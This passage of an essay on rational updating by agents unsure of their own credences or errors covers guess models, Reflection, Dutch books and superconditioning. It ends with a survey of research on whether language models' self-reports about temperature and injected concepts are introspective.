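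Salow's work on such cases suggests a solution. You feel sure when you see your friend, so if you notice that you don't feel sure, you can infer that you are looking at a stranger. But the person in the example isn't good enough at introspection to do this. She can recognize the sure feeling when she has it, but when she has the ambiguous feeling, she can't tell whether it is ambiguous or even that she is guessing, and introspecting again doesn't help.

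This leaves three possibilities:

- It is your friend, and you guess "friend" (probability 1/2).
- It is a stranger, and you guess "friend" (probability 1/4).
- It is a stranger, and you guess "stranger" (probability 1/4).

Let x be your planned credence, after guessing "friend", that it is your friend. Under squared error again, the first two possibilities contribute 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/4 × x² to your expected error. This is lowest when x = 2/3, because it is your friend in two-thirds of the cases in which you guess "friend". You guess "stranger" only when it is a stranger, so your planned credence after that guess that it is your friend should be 0.

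The table compares this with other plans. An externalist might say that seeing your friend gives you conclusive evidence that it is your friend, while seeing a stranger gives you no evidence either way. Conditionalizing would then give you a credence of 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

| Plan | Credence planned for "friend" | Credence planned for "stranger" | Expected error if you never slip | Expected error given your slips |
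|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the person's appearance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditionalize on the evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Auto-epistemic conditionalization | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Isaacs and Russell's best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

If you never made mistakes, auto-epistemic conditionalization would be perfect. Because you do make them, it is no better than ignoring the person's appearance, and conditionalizing on the evidence is worse than ignoring the person's appearance.

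The best plan tells you to be unsure when you see your friend and certain when you see a stranger. Isaacs and Russell remark that this reverses what one would naturally say, since you are good at recognizing your friend and bad at recognizing strangers. But you can't always follow the plan when you see a stranger, and half the time you will end up with a credence of 2/3 that the stranger is your friend.

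The move from 1/2 to 2/3 doesn't come from conditionalizing on any fact about who came in, since that could only give you a credence of 0, 1/2 or 1. (Whether it counts as conditionalizing on something else, such as your guess, is a separate question.)

The plan also depends on an accurate estimate of your own errors. If you respond to a fraction q of strangers as you would to your friend, your credence after guessing "friend" should be 1/(1 + q). That is about 0.91 if one stranger in ten fools you, but only 0.5 if they all do. If you can't tell when you are guessing, you may find it hard to estimate q, though you could keep a record of how often you greeted the wrong person.

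### The clock and Gallow's rule

For the twelve-position clock, Isaacs and Russell assume that your guess is equally likely to be correct, one position too low or one position too high. Suppose you guess 12. The probability that the hand is at 11 and you guess 12 is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36, and the probability is the same with the hand at 12 or at 1. The best plan for a guess of 12 is therefore to have a credence of 1/3 in each of 11, 12 and 1.

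An externalist would get these credences by conditionalizing on "the hand is at 11, 12 or 1". But Isaacs and Russell never assumed that you learned this proposition. The three positions are the ones you might take to be 12. In their framework, we can sometimes derive an agent's evidence from their pattern of errors, and we don't need to specify it beforehand.

Schwarz is surprised that conditionalization comes out best here, since the plan Isaacs and Russell prove optimal looks to him more like Gallow's rule. He doesn't try to resolve the puzzle, but the optimal plan fits both rules in this case. Gallow's rule gives each position the probability that the hand was there, supposing that you carried out your plan for 12, which is again 1/3 for each of 11, 12 and 1. It doesn't matter whether you learn from experience the exact position or only the three-position interval around it, because each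 interval corresponds to exactly one position of the hand.

Conditionalizing on the interval matches Gallow's rule because all three positions are equally likely to make you guess 12. If you guessed correctly 80% of the time and erred 10% of the time in each direction, Gallow's rule and the guess model would both give 0.8 to 12 and 0.1 to each neighbour. Conditionalizing on the interval would still give 1/3 to each position, so it would no longer be the best plan.

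The errors also remove the bias in the earlier version of the clock game, where your friend sets the hand to 12 if you are popular and otherwise to 11 or 1. Your prior credence that you are popular is 1/3. If you always conditionalized on the correct interval, you would expect this credence to rise to 4/9. But if you slip as Isaacs and Russell describe, you will sometimes respond to a hand at 11 as if it were at 10. The interval around 10 contains 11 but not 12, so you become certain that you are unpopular. With these slips, which the plan was designed to allow for, your expected future credence is exactly 1/3, so the plan is unbiased.

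Schultheis argues that allowing for errors does not generally favour conditionalizing on the evidence, though an externalist might hope it would. She agrees that Schoenfield's theorem doesn't establish which rule a fallible agent should adopt. But she proves that, in a wide range of cases where the two kinds of conditionalization disagree, an agent that is confident enough of identifying its evidence correctly should prefer a bolder rule to ordinary conditionalization. Under the bolder rule, the agent conditionalizes on having the evidence it thinks it has and having identified it correctly. For the twelve-position clock, this means being certain of whichever position it guesses, which is the better plan when its success rate is above the two-thirds threshold worked out earlier.

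### When conditionalization is the best plan

The formula for guess models implies that conditionalizing on a set of states is the best response to a guess only if every state in the set is equally likely to produce that guess and no other state ever produces it. The clock with equal error rates meets this condition, but the café does not, because you always guess "friend" when the person is your friend and also guess it half the time when the person is a stranger.

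Isaacs and Russell also prove that conditionalizing on the true cell of a partition is the best plan if and only if the agent never guesses a state in the wrong cell and the chance of making any particular guess is the same for every state within a cell. The parent meets both conditions. She never mistakes a nap day for a day without a nap, and on nap days her guess is the same whether or not her daughter will be cranky. Her beliefs are perfectly sensitive to the nap and to nothing else about the evening. Isaacs and Russell doubt that real agents are generally like this.

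Meehan and Zhang defend conditionalization by comparing rules on their total expected accuracy across all learning situations, including those in which evidence isn't transparent. They consider only rules that respond to a given piece of evidence the same way in every situation, and conditionalization comes out best among these. The result depends heavily on this restriction, which excludes plans adjusted to the errors an agent is likely to make in a particular situation. In the café, such an adjustment reduced the expected error from 0.31 to 0.17. An agent that knows which situation it is in would need some reason to give up that improvement.

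Guess models are also limited by two assumptions: that the agent always ends up with credences it planned for some state, and that its mistakes don't depend on which plan it adopts. Isaacs and Russell describe a man who violates the first assumption. His brother is a finalist in a music competition and wants to get into a conservatoire. About 90% of similar applicants who win such a competition get in, compared with about 10% of those who don't. But the man is so emotionally involved that he can only have a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1 that his brother will get in. If he aims for 0.8 or higher, he ends up at 1; if he aims for 0.2 or lower, at 0; and if he aims for anything in between, at 0.5.

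If his brother wins, he can't have the credence of 0.9 that conditionalization recommends. On squared error, he should go to 1, because a credence of 1 has an expected error of 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. On the logarithmic measure of accuracy, he should stay at 0.5, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite. Both measures are strictly proper, and they gave the same results for the friend and the clock. They differ here because he has to choose between missing some of the truth and risking a serious error, and the two measures penalize these differently.

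Under squared error, an anxious agent with the same limitation should stay at 0.5 after the verdict "anxious". Its evidence supports a credence of 0.66, and going to 1 lowers the expected error only if the supported credence is above 0.75.

Gallow calls an agent "extremely modest" if it thinks it might adopt credences that its plan doesn't assign to any outcome, and says he has no advice for such an agent. Isaacs and Russell can still represent the agent with a more general planning model, which directly specifies how likely each plan is to produce each set of credences in each state. But this model provides no general formula for the best plan.

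### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz agrees with much of this approach but finds guess models artificial, because conditionalizing doesn't seem to involve guessing which world is actual. Even if some rules require a guess, he sees no reason why every plan should involve the same guess.

Isaacs and Russell had anticipated part of this. They say that a guess can be a device for calculating how the agent's credences will correlate with the state of the world. It need not be a real psychological event, and the agent need not have any opinion about it. They compare it with the imaginary propositions in Schwarz's own theory. This is a good reply to the complaint about psychology.

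Schultheis raises a worry about plans that tell you to conditionalize on your guess about your evidence. An externalist should think that you could be wrong about what you guessed, so you might misapply the plan. Defining your "guess" as whichever part of the plan you end up carrying out also helps with this worry, because the error rates then already include any further slips.

The reply doesn't explain why the errors should be the same for every plan. This assumption is plausible in the café, because you have trouble recognizing people and probably would whatever credences you planned. It is less plausible for mistakes in reasoning. According to Horowitz, Schoenfield's defence of suspending judgement when you might be hypoxic depends on an impaired pilot being able to suspend judgement more reliably than she can calculate. A guess model can't represent that advantage, because it gives both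 plans the same pattern of errors.

Schwarz also objects to how Isaacs and Russell decide which updates are available to an agent. In their model, the available updates are all the possible plans to follow some rule. He sees no reason to think that every way of updating amounts to such a plan, and thinks their proofs depend on implausible restrictions on the alternatives. Isaacs and Russell agree that in their most general models the rule just labels the dispositions being compared. They liken the project to designing a robot from a stock of parts. But finding the best robot requires a list of the parts, and nobody has supplied one for human beings, including Schwarz, as he admits.

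Schwarz also complains that the approach mixes ideal norms with second-best ones. If your evidence supports a proposition to degree 0.8 but you can only have a credence of 0, 0.5 or 1, we can ask which of these would be best for you. But he thinks we should add that all three are wrong, because you ought to have a credence of 0.8. Having an imperfect temperature sensor, by contrast, doesn't make you irrational.

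He also points out that the approach is less externalist than it looks. On Timothy Williamson's view, if your friend comes in and you recognize her, you know that it is her and can rationally be certain, even though the same disposition would have misled you about a stranger. Isaacs and Russell instead weigh the two cases by their prior probabilities, so you can't be certain even when you are looking at your friend. They could answer that you have to choose your plan before you know who will come in. An externalist who thinks the rational response depends on who actually came in would say that the best plan beforehand doesn't settle what that response is.

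When an agent doubts its introspection, whether its credence is fully rational depends on whether poor introspection is more like a bad sensor or more like being unable to have a credence of 0.8. If it is like a bad sensor, 2/3 could be the credence a perfectly rational person would have in the café. But if rationality requires you to recognize your own feeling of uncertainty, 2/3 is only the best you can do. Ideally, you would notice that you were unsure and conclude that you were looking at a stranger.

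## Updates that leave an agent unsure of its own credences

Suppose a woman in the café responds to a stranger as she would to her old friend. She can't tell that she is guessing, so she may not know how confident she has become. Philosophers disagree about whether such a change in credence can be conditionalization. The answer depends on whether the agent must conditionalize on the true cell of a partition or just on whatever she learned. Even if she does neither, her update may still be conditionalization in a larger space of possibilities.

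### The coin

Zollman and Dorst's agent will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, and will otherwise stay at 0.5 without knowing that she has. She knows this in advance, so the expected value of her future credence in heads is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Her present credence is 0.5, so she violates Reflection. She can't fix this by raising her present credence to 0.75. Tails would then leave her credence at 0.75, and her expected future credence would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. She would have to keep raising it until she was certain, before the toss, that the coin would land heads.

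If she learns nothing when the coin lands tails, then in both cases she conditionalizes on what she learned, and an externalist about evidence can accept her update. But her two possible pieces of evidence, "heads" and a tautology, are both true when the coin lands heads, so they don't form a partition. If she conditionalized on having learned nothing, she would become certain of tails. Likewise, a woman in the café who conditionalized on her evidence would have a credence of 1 if her friend came in and 0.5 if a stranger did.

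The agent can stay at 0.5 only because she doesn't know that this is her credence. Zollman and Dorst compare her with an "unstable" agent, who has the same credences in heads but always knows what they are. When the unstable agent finds that her credence is 0.5, she ought to conclude that the coin landed tails, because she was certain that heads would make her certain. To stay at 0.5, she has to start believing that the coin may have landed heads without making her certain. Her earlier credence in that possibility was 0, and conditionalization never raises a credence of 0.

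### Leaving the decision to your future self

Zollman and Dorst say that an agent values her future credences if, for every decision she might face, she expects to do at least as well by leaving it to her future self as by making it now. The agent with the coin does value them. If the coin lands heads, her future self will know and choose accordingly. If it lands tails, her future self will choose exactly as she would today.

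Her update has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. She could satisfy Reflection by ignoring the coin and staying at 0.5 whatever happened, but her expected error would then be 0.25. Becoming certain of tails when the coin lands tails would be better still, but if she can't do that, she has little reason to ignore information just to satisfy Reflection.

Being unsure of your credences isn't always this harmless. In the twelve-position clock example, if you always conditionalize on the correct three-position interval, you will favour the wrong answer about whether the hand points to an odd or even number, wherever it is. If the hand is at 12, you have a credence of 1/3 in each of 11, 12 and 1, so you are 2/3 confident that the number is odd. If it is at 1, you are 2/3 confident that the number is even. You would lose every even-money bet on odd or even that you chose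 to make, so before looking, you should not want your future self to make such bets.

Suppose that rational updates always have value in the sense just described. Dorst states in *Polarization is not (standard) Bayesian* (2022) that they are then always conditionalizations on a partition if and only if rational credences are introspective, meaning that whenever a credence is rational, it is also rational to be certain that it is rational.

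In one direction, an agent that learns the true cell of a partition, and knows which credences each cell supports, can work out which credences are now rational. The other direction needs the assumption that the agent values her future credences. Without it, the unstable agent, who doesn't value hers, would be a counterexample, because she always knows her own credences but doesn't update by conditionalizing on a partition.

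The result is about knowing which credences are rational, but the agent with the coin doesn't know which credences she has. An agent can know one without knowing the other, as in Carr's example of Jane, who knew her credence exactly but not whether it was rational. We can apply the result to the coin if we assume that 1 and 0.5 are the rational responses to heads and tails, and that the agent knows she will respond rationally. Then, since her update has value and leaves her unsure which credence is rational, it can't be conditionalization on a partition.

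Dorst is interested in people who can predict that mixed evidence, or discussion with like-minded friends, will push their opinions in a particular direction. Standard Bayesian models cannot account for this, because Reflection is a theorem in all of them. Dorst suggests that a successful Bayesian account has to drop the requirement that rational credences be introspective. One could instead conclude that people who polarize predictably are being irrational.

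### Conditionalization in a larger space

In *Superconditioning*, Simon Huttegger works out when we can redescribe a change of credence as conditionalization on propositions the agent may be unable to grasp. The method goes back to Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. We split each possibility the agent distinguishes into finer ones, whose probabilities add up to the agent's old credence in it. We then look for a proposition in this larger space that yields the new credences when we conditionalize on it.

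For a single change of credence over finitely many possibilities, such a proposition exists if and only if the agent hasn't given positive credence to anything that previously had a credence of 0. This condition is so weak that an agent who panics and jumps from 0.3 to 0.99 meets it. Both changes in the coin case also meet it, because going from 0.5 to 1 is conditionalizing on heads and staying at 0.5 is conditionalizing on a tautology. The unstable agent fails it when the coin lands tails, because she gives positive credence to a possibility she had ruled out.

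Huttegger also considers the whole set of credences the agent might end up with. We can represent them as the results of conditionalizing on the cells of a single partition if and only if the agent's prior is a weighted average of them. The weights must be non-negative, sum to 1, and be the same for every proposition. Each weight is the probability of one cell.

Isaacs and Russell's best plan for the café leaves you with a credence of either 2/3 or 0 that the person is your friend. Your prior is 0.5, so the weight on 2/3 has to be 0.75:

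0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5

To build the larger space, we multiply the credences in each possible outcome by that outcome's weight:

| | Cell leading to 2/3 | Cell leading to 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stranger | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The left-hand cell corresponds to your guessing "friend", and conditionalizing on it gives 0.50/0.75, or 2/3. These numbers come from the probabilities of the three possibilities in the original story. Conditionalizing on your guess can move your credence from 1/2 to 2/3 even if you can't tell what you guessed, whereas conditionalizing on a fact about who came in could not.

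The same construction fails for the coin if we require a positive weight for every outcome that the agent considers possible. If we put a weight of w on a credence of 1 and the remaining weight on a credence of 0.5, the average is 0.5 + 0.5w, which equals the prior only if w is 0. Huttegger's theorem permits weights of 0, so the coin technically passes, but only in a model where the cell that makes the agent certain of heads has no probability, even though she thinks she has an even chance of becoming certain.

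Huttegger holds that rational learning requires such a model to exist. Without one, no partition of evidence could have produced the changes, even a partition that the agent could never describe. An externalist will reply that the agent with the coin did learn something, and that her possible evidence overlaps. Huttegger doubts that cases with overlapping evidence are fully learning situations, partly because they allow the biased inquiries that Salow describes, though he doesn't consider this decisive.

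We learn little about how an agent reasons from the fact that it meets the condition. In one of Huttegger's examples, an agent will end up in one of two states of opinion, and in either state it has a credence of 0.1 that it is in that state and 0.9 that it is in the other. The agent is therefore badly misled about its own opinions. Yet if its prior gives each state 0.5, the two sets of credences, weighted equally, average to the prior, and we can redescribe the change as conditionalization.

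If we swap the two sets of credences, the agent is 0.9 confident of being in whichever state it is in. The average is still 0.5, so the condition still holds. The mixture test therefore can't distinguish an agent with a fairly accurate view of its own credences from one that has them backwards. The clock case passes too, since the agent's twelve possible sets of credences average back to 1/12 for each position.

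Huttegger mentions a model by Brian Skyrms in which an engineer sees an automaton's probabilities change in ways that don't look like conditionalization. The automaton may still be conditionalizing at the level of its machine language, which the engineer can't inspect. We can use the mixture condition to check whether this is possible, but someone would have to examine the machine to find out whether it is happening.

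### Van Fraassen's principle and its exceptions

Bas van Fraassen introduced Reflection in 1984 in a form that is stronger than the requirement about expected values:

P(H | my future credence in H will be r) = r

On this version, you should treat your future self as an expert, which the agent with the coin does not do. If she supposes that her future credence in heads will be 0.5, she can infer that the coin will land tails, so her conditional credence in heads is 0. The agent that will be 0.9 confident of its own state also violates the principle, although it satisfies the version about expected values. If it supposes that it will be 0.9 confident of being in a given state, it is certain that it will be in that state.

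*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases in which you clearly shouldn't trust your future self. In one, from David Christensen, a drug makes people 0.99 confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you know you are about to take it, van Fraassen's principle requires you to be 0.99 confident now.

Briggs proposes a qualified principle, on which you should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that whatever you conditionalize on will be true. The proof assumes that you know your present credences and that your possible evidence forms a partition. The possible evidence of the agent with the coin does not form a partition, so the proof gives her no reason to satisfy Reflection.

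When you expect to fall short of these conditions, Briggs subtracts a correction from your future credence:

P(H | my future credence in H will be r) = r − D

D measures how far you expect r to exceed the credence that your future evidence will justify. Suppose you are 90% confident that a magician knows how a fair coin landed. He will name a side whether or not he knows, and he is so persuasive that you will become certain he is right. Your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of heads, should be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so D is 0.05. For the agent with the coin, D is 0.5 when r is 0.5. She knows in advance that a credence of 0.5 will be far too high, but she will be able to use this knowledge only if she knows that she has that credence.

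Briggs shows that the corrected formula follows from the probability axioms, so every agent with coherent credences already satisfies it. The formula is still useful for working out how much to trust your future self.

Van Fraassen also argued in 1995 that anyone who conditionalizes has to satisfy Reflection. According to Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Weisberg (2007) objected in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge* that this argument also requires the agent to be certain that she will conditionalize and that she will know her new credences. The agent with the coin thinks there is an even chance that she won't know them. Since the case is about her not knowing, using van Fraassen's argument against her would beg the question.

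### A guaranteed loss

Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection is a Dutch book. A bookie needs only two bets against the agent with the coin. Today he offers her a bet that wins her 25 cents if her credence in heads tomorrow is 0.5 and loses her 25 cents if it is 1. She thinks the two credences are equally likely, so the bet seems fair to her. If her credence tomorrow is 0.5, he sells her a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, which also seems fair to her.

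If the coin lands heads, she loses 25 cents on today's bet and he doesn't offer the ticket. If it lands tails, she wins 25 cents and then wastes 50 cents on the ticket. She is 25 cents worse off in both cases.

Briggs denies that this makes her incoherent. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation must be wrong about something, but someone who suspects that she has contradictory beliefs may be right about that. Briggs calls the suspicion self-doubt. To distinguish it from incoherence, Briggs holds the agent's actual bets fixed and considers how they would turn out in other possibilities, including those in which she would not have made them. If the bets lose in all of these possibilities, the agent is incoherent.

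If the coin lands heads, the agent makes only today's bet and loses 25 cents, but the same bet would have won had the coin landed tails. The agent is therefore self-doubting but coherent by Briggs's test. An agent that violates conditionalization fails the test because its bets lose in every possibility where what it learned is true.

Mahtani objects in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test wrongly counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. Rescorla agrees, and says this happens because Briggs considers only possibilities in which the agent's new evidence is true. Suppose you know that you will take Christensen's drug, and that afterwards you will know you are 0.99 confident that you can fly. If your evidence includes the fact that you have this credence, you have it in every possibility Briggs considers, and you lose van Fraassen's bets in all of them. The test therefore counts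 you as incoherent, although you have only foreseen what the drug will do.

Rescorla himself objects that the bookie has to know what the agent's credence is tomorrow. If the coin lands tails and he mistakenly thinks her credence is 1, he won't offer the ticket, and she will keep her 25 cents. Van Fraassen could reply that she surely knows her own credence, so it is fair to let the bookie know it too. Rescorla denies that she must know it. For example, a defence lawyer who is privately confident that his client is guilty may persuade himself that he has no such confidence.

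Some philosophers think that this sort of mistake exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss anyway. In 1973 Soshichi Uchii argued that if you are certain that your credence in something is 0.4 when it is 0.6, you will accept a losing bet on what your credence is. Rescorla follows Roush in replying that your credence might have been 0.4, in which case you would have won. Similarly, if a coin has landed tails and you haven't seen it, a bet on heads will lose, but the loss isn't guaranteed in the relevant sense because the coin could have landed heads.

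Rescorla then considers cases where an agent and a bookie both become certain of the same cell of a partition, which may be the wrong one. In these cases, any agent that doesn't conditionalize is open to a guaranteed loss, but an agent with coherent credences that conditionalizes is not, even if it violates Reflection. This result doesn't directly settle the coin case, because tails doesn't make the agent certain of any cell. It also relies on a demanding notion of guaranteed loss, in which the agent must lose even in outcomes where what it has become certain of is false.

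Rescorla allows that there may be a good Dutch book argument for a much weaker principle, which would apply only to agents whose access to their own credences is perfect and could not fail. He finds the principle harmless because no such agents exist.

### What the agent's bets reveal

The bookie might be able to work out the agent's credences from what she does. Zollman and Dorst investigate this by comparing three ways of betting. They assume that the agent always acts on her credences, and that both she and the bookie know this. The agent has all the evidence the bookie has, and the bookie can't solve problems that are too hard for her.

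Suppose first that she has to post a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads, and that the bookie can buy or sell at that price. Today he buys a ticket from her for 50 cents. Tomorrow, if she posts a price of $1, he does nothing and collects on his ticket. If she posts 50 cents, he sells her two tickets, which are worthless because she posts that price only when the coin has landed tails. She loses 50 cents either way.

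The natural reply is that she can learn from the price too. If she notices she is about to post 50 cents, she can infer that the coin landed tails and change the price to 0. She then avoids the loss, but she also no longer violates Reflection, because her future credence in heads will be 1 or 0, with an expected value of 0.5. If she fails to draw the inference, the bookie can exploit her. The unstable agent cannot avoid the loss this way, because she already knows her credence is 0.5 and learns nothing from the price.

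Posting prices arguably forces an agent to find out her own credences, so in Zollman and Dorst's next set-up the bookie proposes each bet, and the agent accepts it if it seems fair or better. Today he buys ten heads tickets from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one back for 99 cents. If she accepts, the coin must have landed heads, and he keeps the other nine. If she refuses, it must have landed tails, and he offers her twenty heads tickets for $10. Her credence in heads is then 0.5, so the offer seems fair and she accepts.

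She loses $4.99 if the coin lands heads and $5 if it lands tails. Again, she can protect herself by learning from her own refusal of the 99-cent ticket. Until she learns from something she does, though, her ignorance can affect her behaviour. Suppose her first decision tomorrow is whether to take a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. She will take it however the coin landed, so she learns nothing from taking it. If she had worked out that the coin landed tails, she would have refused it.

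In a fixed-option book, the bookie has to choose all his bets today and can't adjust them to what the agent does. He can still beat the unstable agent with these two bets:

| | Heads, and she becomes certain | Heads, but she stays at 0.5 | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −$1 | −$100 | +$2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | $0 | +$7 | −$3 |
| Total | −$1 | −$93 | −$1 |

Today she has no credence in the middle column, so the first bet has an expected value of 50 cents. If the coin lands tails, she will split her credence equally between the middle and right-hand columns, and the second bet will have an expected value of $2. If she becomes certain of heads, the second bet costs her nothing. She therefore accepts both bets and loses money whatever happens.

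The agent who is unsure of her credences can't lose this way. She accepts today's bets only if their expected value is at least 0. Because she values her future credences, she also expects tomorrow's choices to do at least as well as refusing every bet. The expected total is therefore at least 0 by her present credences, whereas a certain loss would make it negative.

| Betting arrangement | Unstable agent | Unsure of her credences, and doesn't learn from her actions | Unsure of her credences until her actions reveal them |
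|---|---|---|---|
| Posted prices | Loses | Loses | Doesn't lose |
| Offered bets | Loses | Loses | Doesn't lose |
| Fixed options | Loses | Doesn't lose | Doesn't lose |

Whether the agent is coherent thus depends on which arrangement is the right test, which Zollman and Dorst leave open. A test with fixed options detects every set of credences that is incoherent at a single time, and every violation of Reflection by an agent that will know its future credences. But fixed options may restrict the bookie too much if the agent can learn from its own actions.

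### Acting on credences through noise

If the agent knows that she always acts on her credences, she can learn her credence in heads by seeing which bets she accepts, just as she could from a perfectly reliable brain scan. Once she does, she no longer violates Reflection. Her ignorance can last only if something interferes with what she can learn from her actions.

The same assumption explains why some reports of ignorance sound absurd. Van Fraassen has argued that a person who didn't know her own credences could say that there is a 40% chance of rain, but that she has no idea how likely she thinks rain is. This sounds strange if we assume that her first remark reliably expresses her credence, because she could then learn her credence from making it. It would sound much less strange for her to say that she isn't sure what she thinks but would guess 40%.

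Zollman and Dorst discuss two models from cognitive science in which actions don't perfectly reveal credences. In one, the agent acts on her true credence plus a random error. In the other, the sampling model, she draws samples from her beliefs and acts on their average. If her credence in heads is 0.6, each sample comes up heads with probability 0.6. Five samples might give two, three or four heads, so she can't infer her exact credence from the result.

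If the coin landed heads, the agent is certain of heads, so under the sampling model every sample will be "heads". If it landed tails, her credence in heads is 0.5, and each sample is equally likely to be "heads" or "tails". Suppose it landed tails and she draws one sample. If the sample is "tails", she knows that she wasn't certain of heads, so the coin must have landed tails. If it is "heads", conditionalizing on the sample raises her credence that the coin landed heads from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3, but she is still unsure what her credence is.

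Before the coin lands, her expected future credence in heads is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0, which is about 0.67. This is still above 0.5, so she still violates Reflection, but by less than before. More samples reduce the violation further, if she draws them all from the credence she has just after the coin lands:

| Samples drawn | Credence in heads if the coin landed tails and every sample is "heads" | Expected future credence in heads |
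|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.52 |

Because of noise, then, the agent can still be unsure of her credence after her first action, but not indefinitely if she keeps learning from new samples. The coin is an easy case because she only has to distinguish certainty from a credence of 0.5. Telling a credence of 0.60 from one of 0.61 would take thousands of samples, and her credence may well have changed by then, so she could easily remain unsure about such small differences.

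Noise also makes a Dutch book harder to define. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails is incoherent, and without noise a bookie could sell her a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.50 and pay out only $1. With noise, she will sometimes refuse one of the tickets, so her loss is no longer guaranteed, and a test for incoherence that required a guaranteed loss would wrongly count her as coherent.

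Zollman and Dorst consider judging the agent by her underlying credences, ignoring the noise in her actions. But if she and the bookie both know that her actions are free of noise, her actions reveal her credences and the original problem returns. If neither can learn anything from her actions, only fixed-option books remain. Ruling out such books is equivalent to requiring that the agent value her future credences. By this standard, the agent with the coin is coherent and the unstable agent is not. Zollman and Dorst acknowledge that it may seem arbitrary to assume the agent and the bookie learn nothing, since even noisy actions carry some information about her credences. They don't know whether a bookie could use that information to guarantee a profit.

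## How accurate language models' reports of their internal states are

The anxious agent knew its hit rate and its false-alarm rate. These rates are hard to measure in people because there is rarely an independent way to check whether someone feels what she says she feels. They are easier to measure in language models, because researchers can read a model's internal states and can also set them before asking the model about them.

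A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. A self-report is a model's statement about its own internal state. Developers train models on vast amounts of human writing, in which people often describe their thoughts and feelings, so a model can produce a convincing self-report that has nothing to do with its activations.

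### What makes a self-report introspective?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They conclude that the model was most likely mimicking how people talk about writing.

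Another of their examples passes the test. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how random its output is. The user chooses it for each conversation, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that its temperature was low, citing the consistency of its answers. The temperature had affected the estimate through the text.

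Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she then correctly says she has a fever, she meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, although anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues require privileged access, which means the process behind a self-report must be more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge.

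In a repeat of the temperature test, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no more accurate than chance at either.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four criteria for counting a model's report of its internal state as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the report internally, rather than through text the model has already produced. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. If a researcher stimulates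 a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it could answer "love" without representing anything about itself. Lindsey accepts that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on this last criterion.

A report could have excellent error rates and still fail the stricter definitions, as the woman's report of her fever does.

### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, tests its Claude models by giving them a known internal state. To get a representation of bread, he records the model's activations when he prompts it to talk about bread, and subtracts its average activations for other words. He adds the result to the activations at one layer while the model responds to a prompt, which explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about. In control trials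 he uses the same prompt and injects nothing.

A trial counts as a success only if the model answers coherently, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the right concept. The order matters because a model that mentioned the concept first could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 control trials, none of the released Claude models reported an injected thought.

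The 20% detection rate comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best, so it is close to an upper limit for this method and these models. The true false-alarm rate may be above zero even though no false alarms were observed, because a model with a 3% rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none in 100 trials. This uncertainty matters because a report's value as evidence depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate.

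The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the model and the question. Lindsey found that base models, which have had only their initial training on text, often reported injections that hadn't happened. None named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also gave many false alarms. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, it answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% of trials with one. Its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of the 50 trials with an injection.

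In one odd failure, after Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model denied that there was an injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. With stronger injections, the model talks about the concept instead of answering the question. Even successful answers tend to include details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought feels intense, and Lindsey warns that the model may be making these up.

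To test whether the injections simply make a model more likely to say yes, he injected the same concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise.

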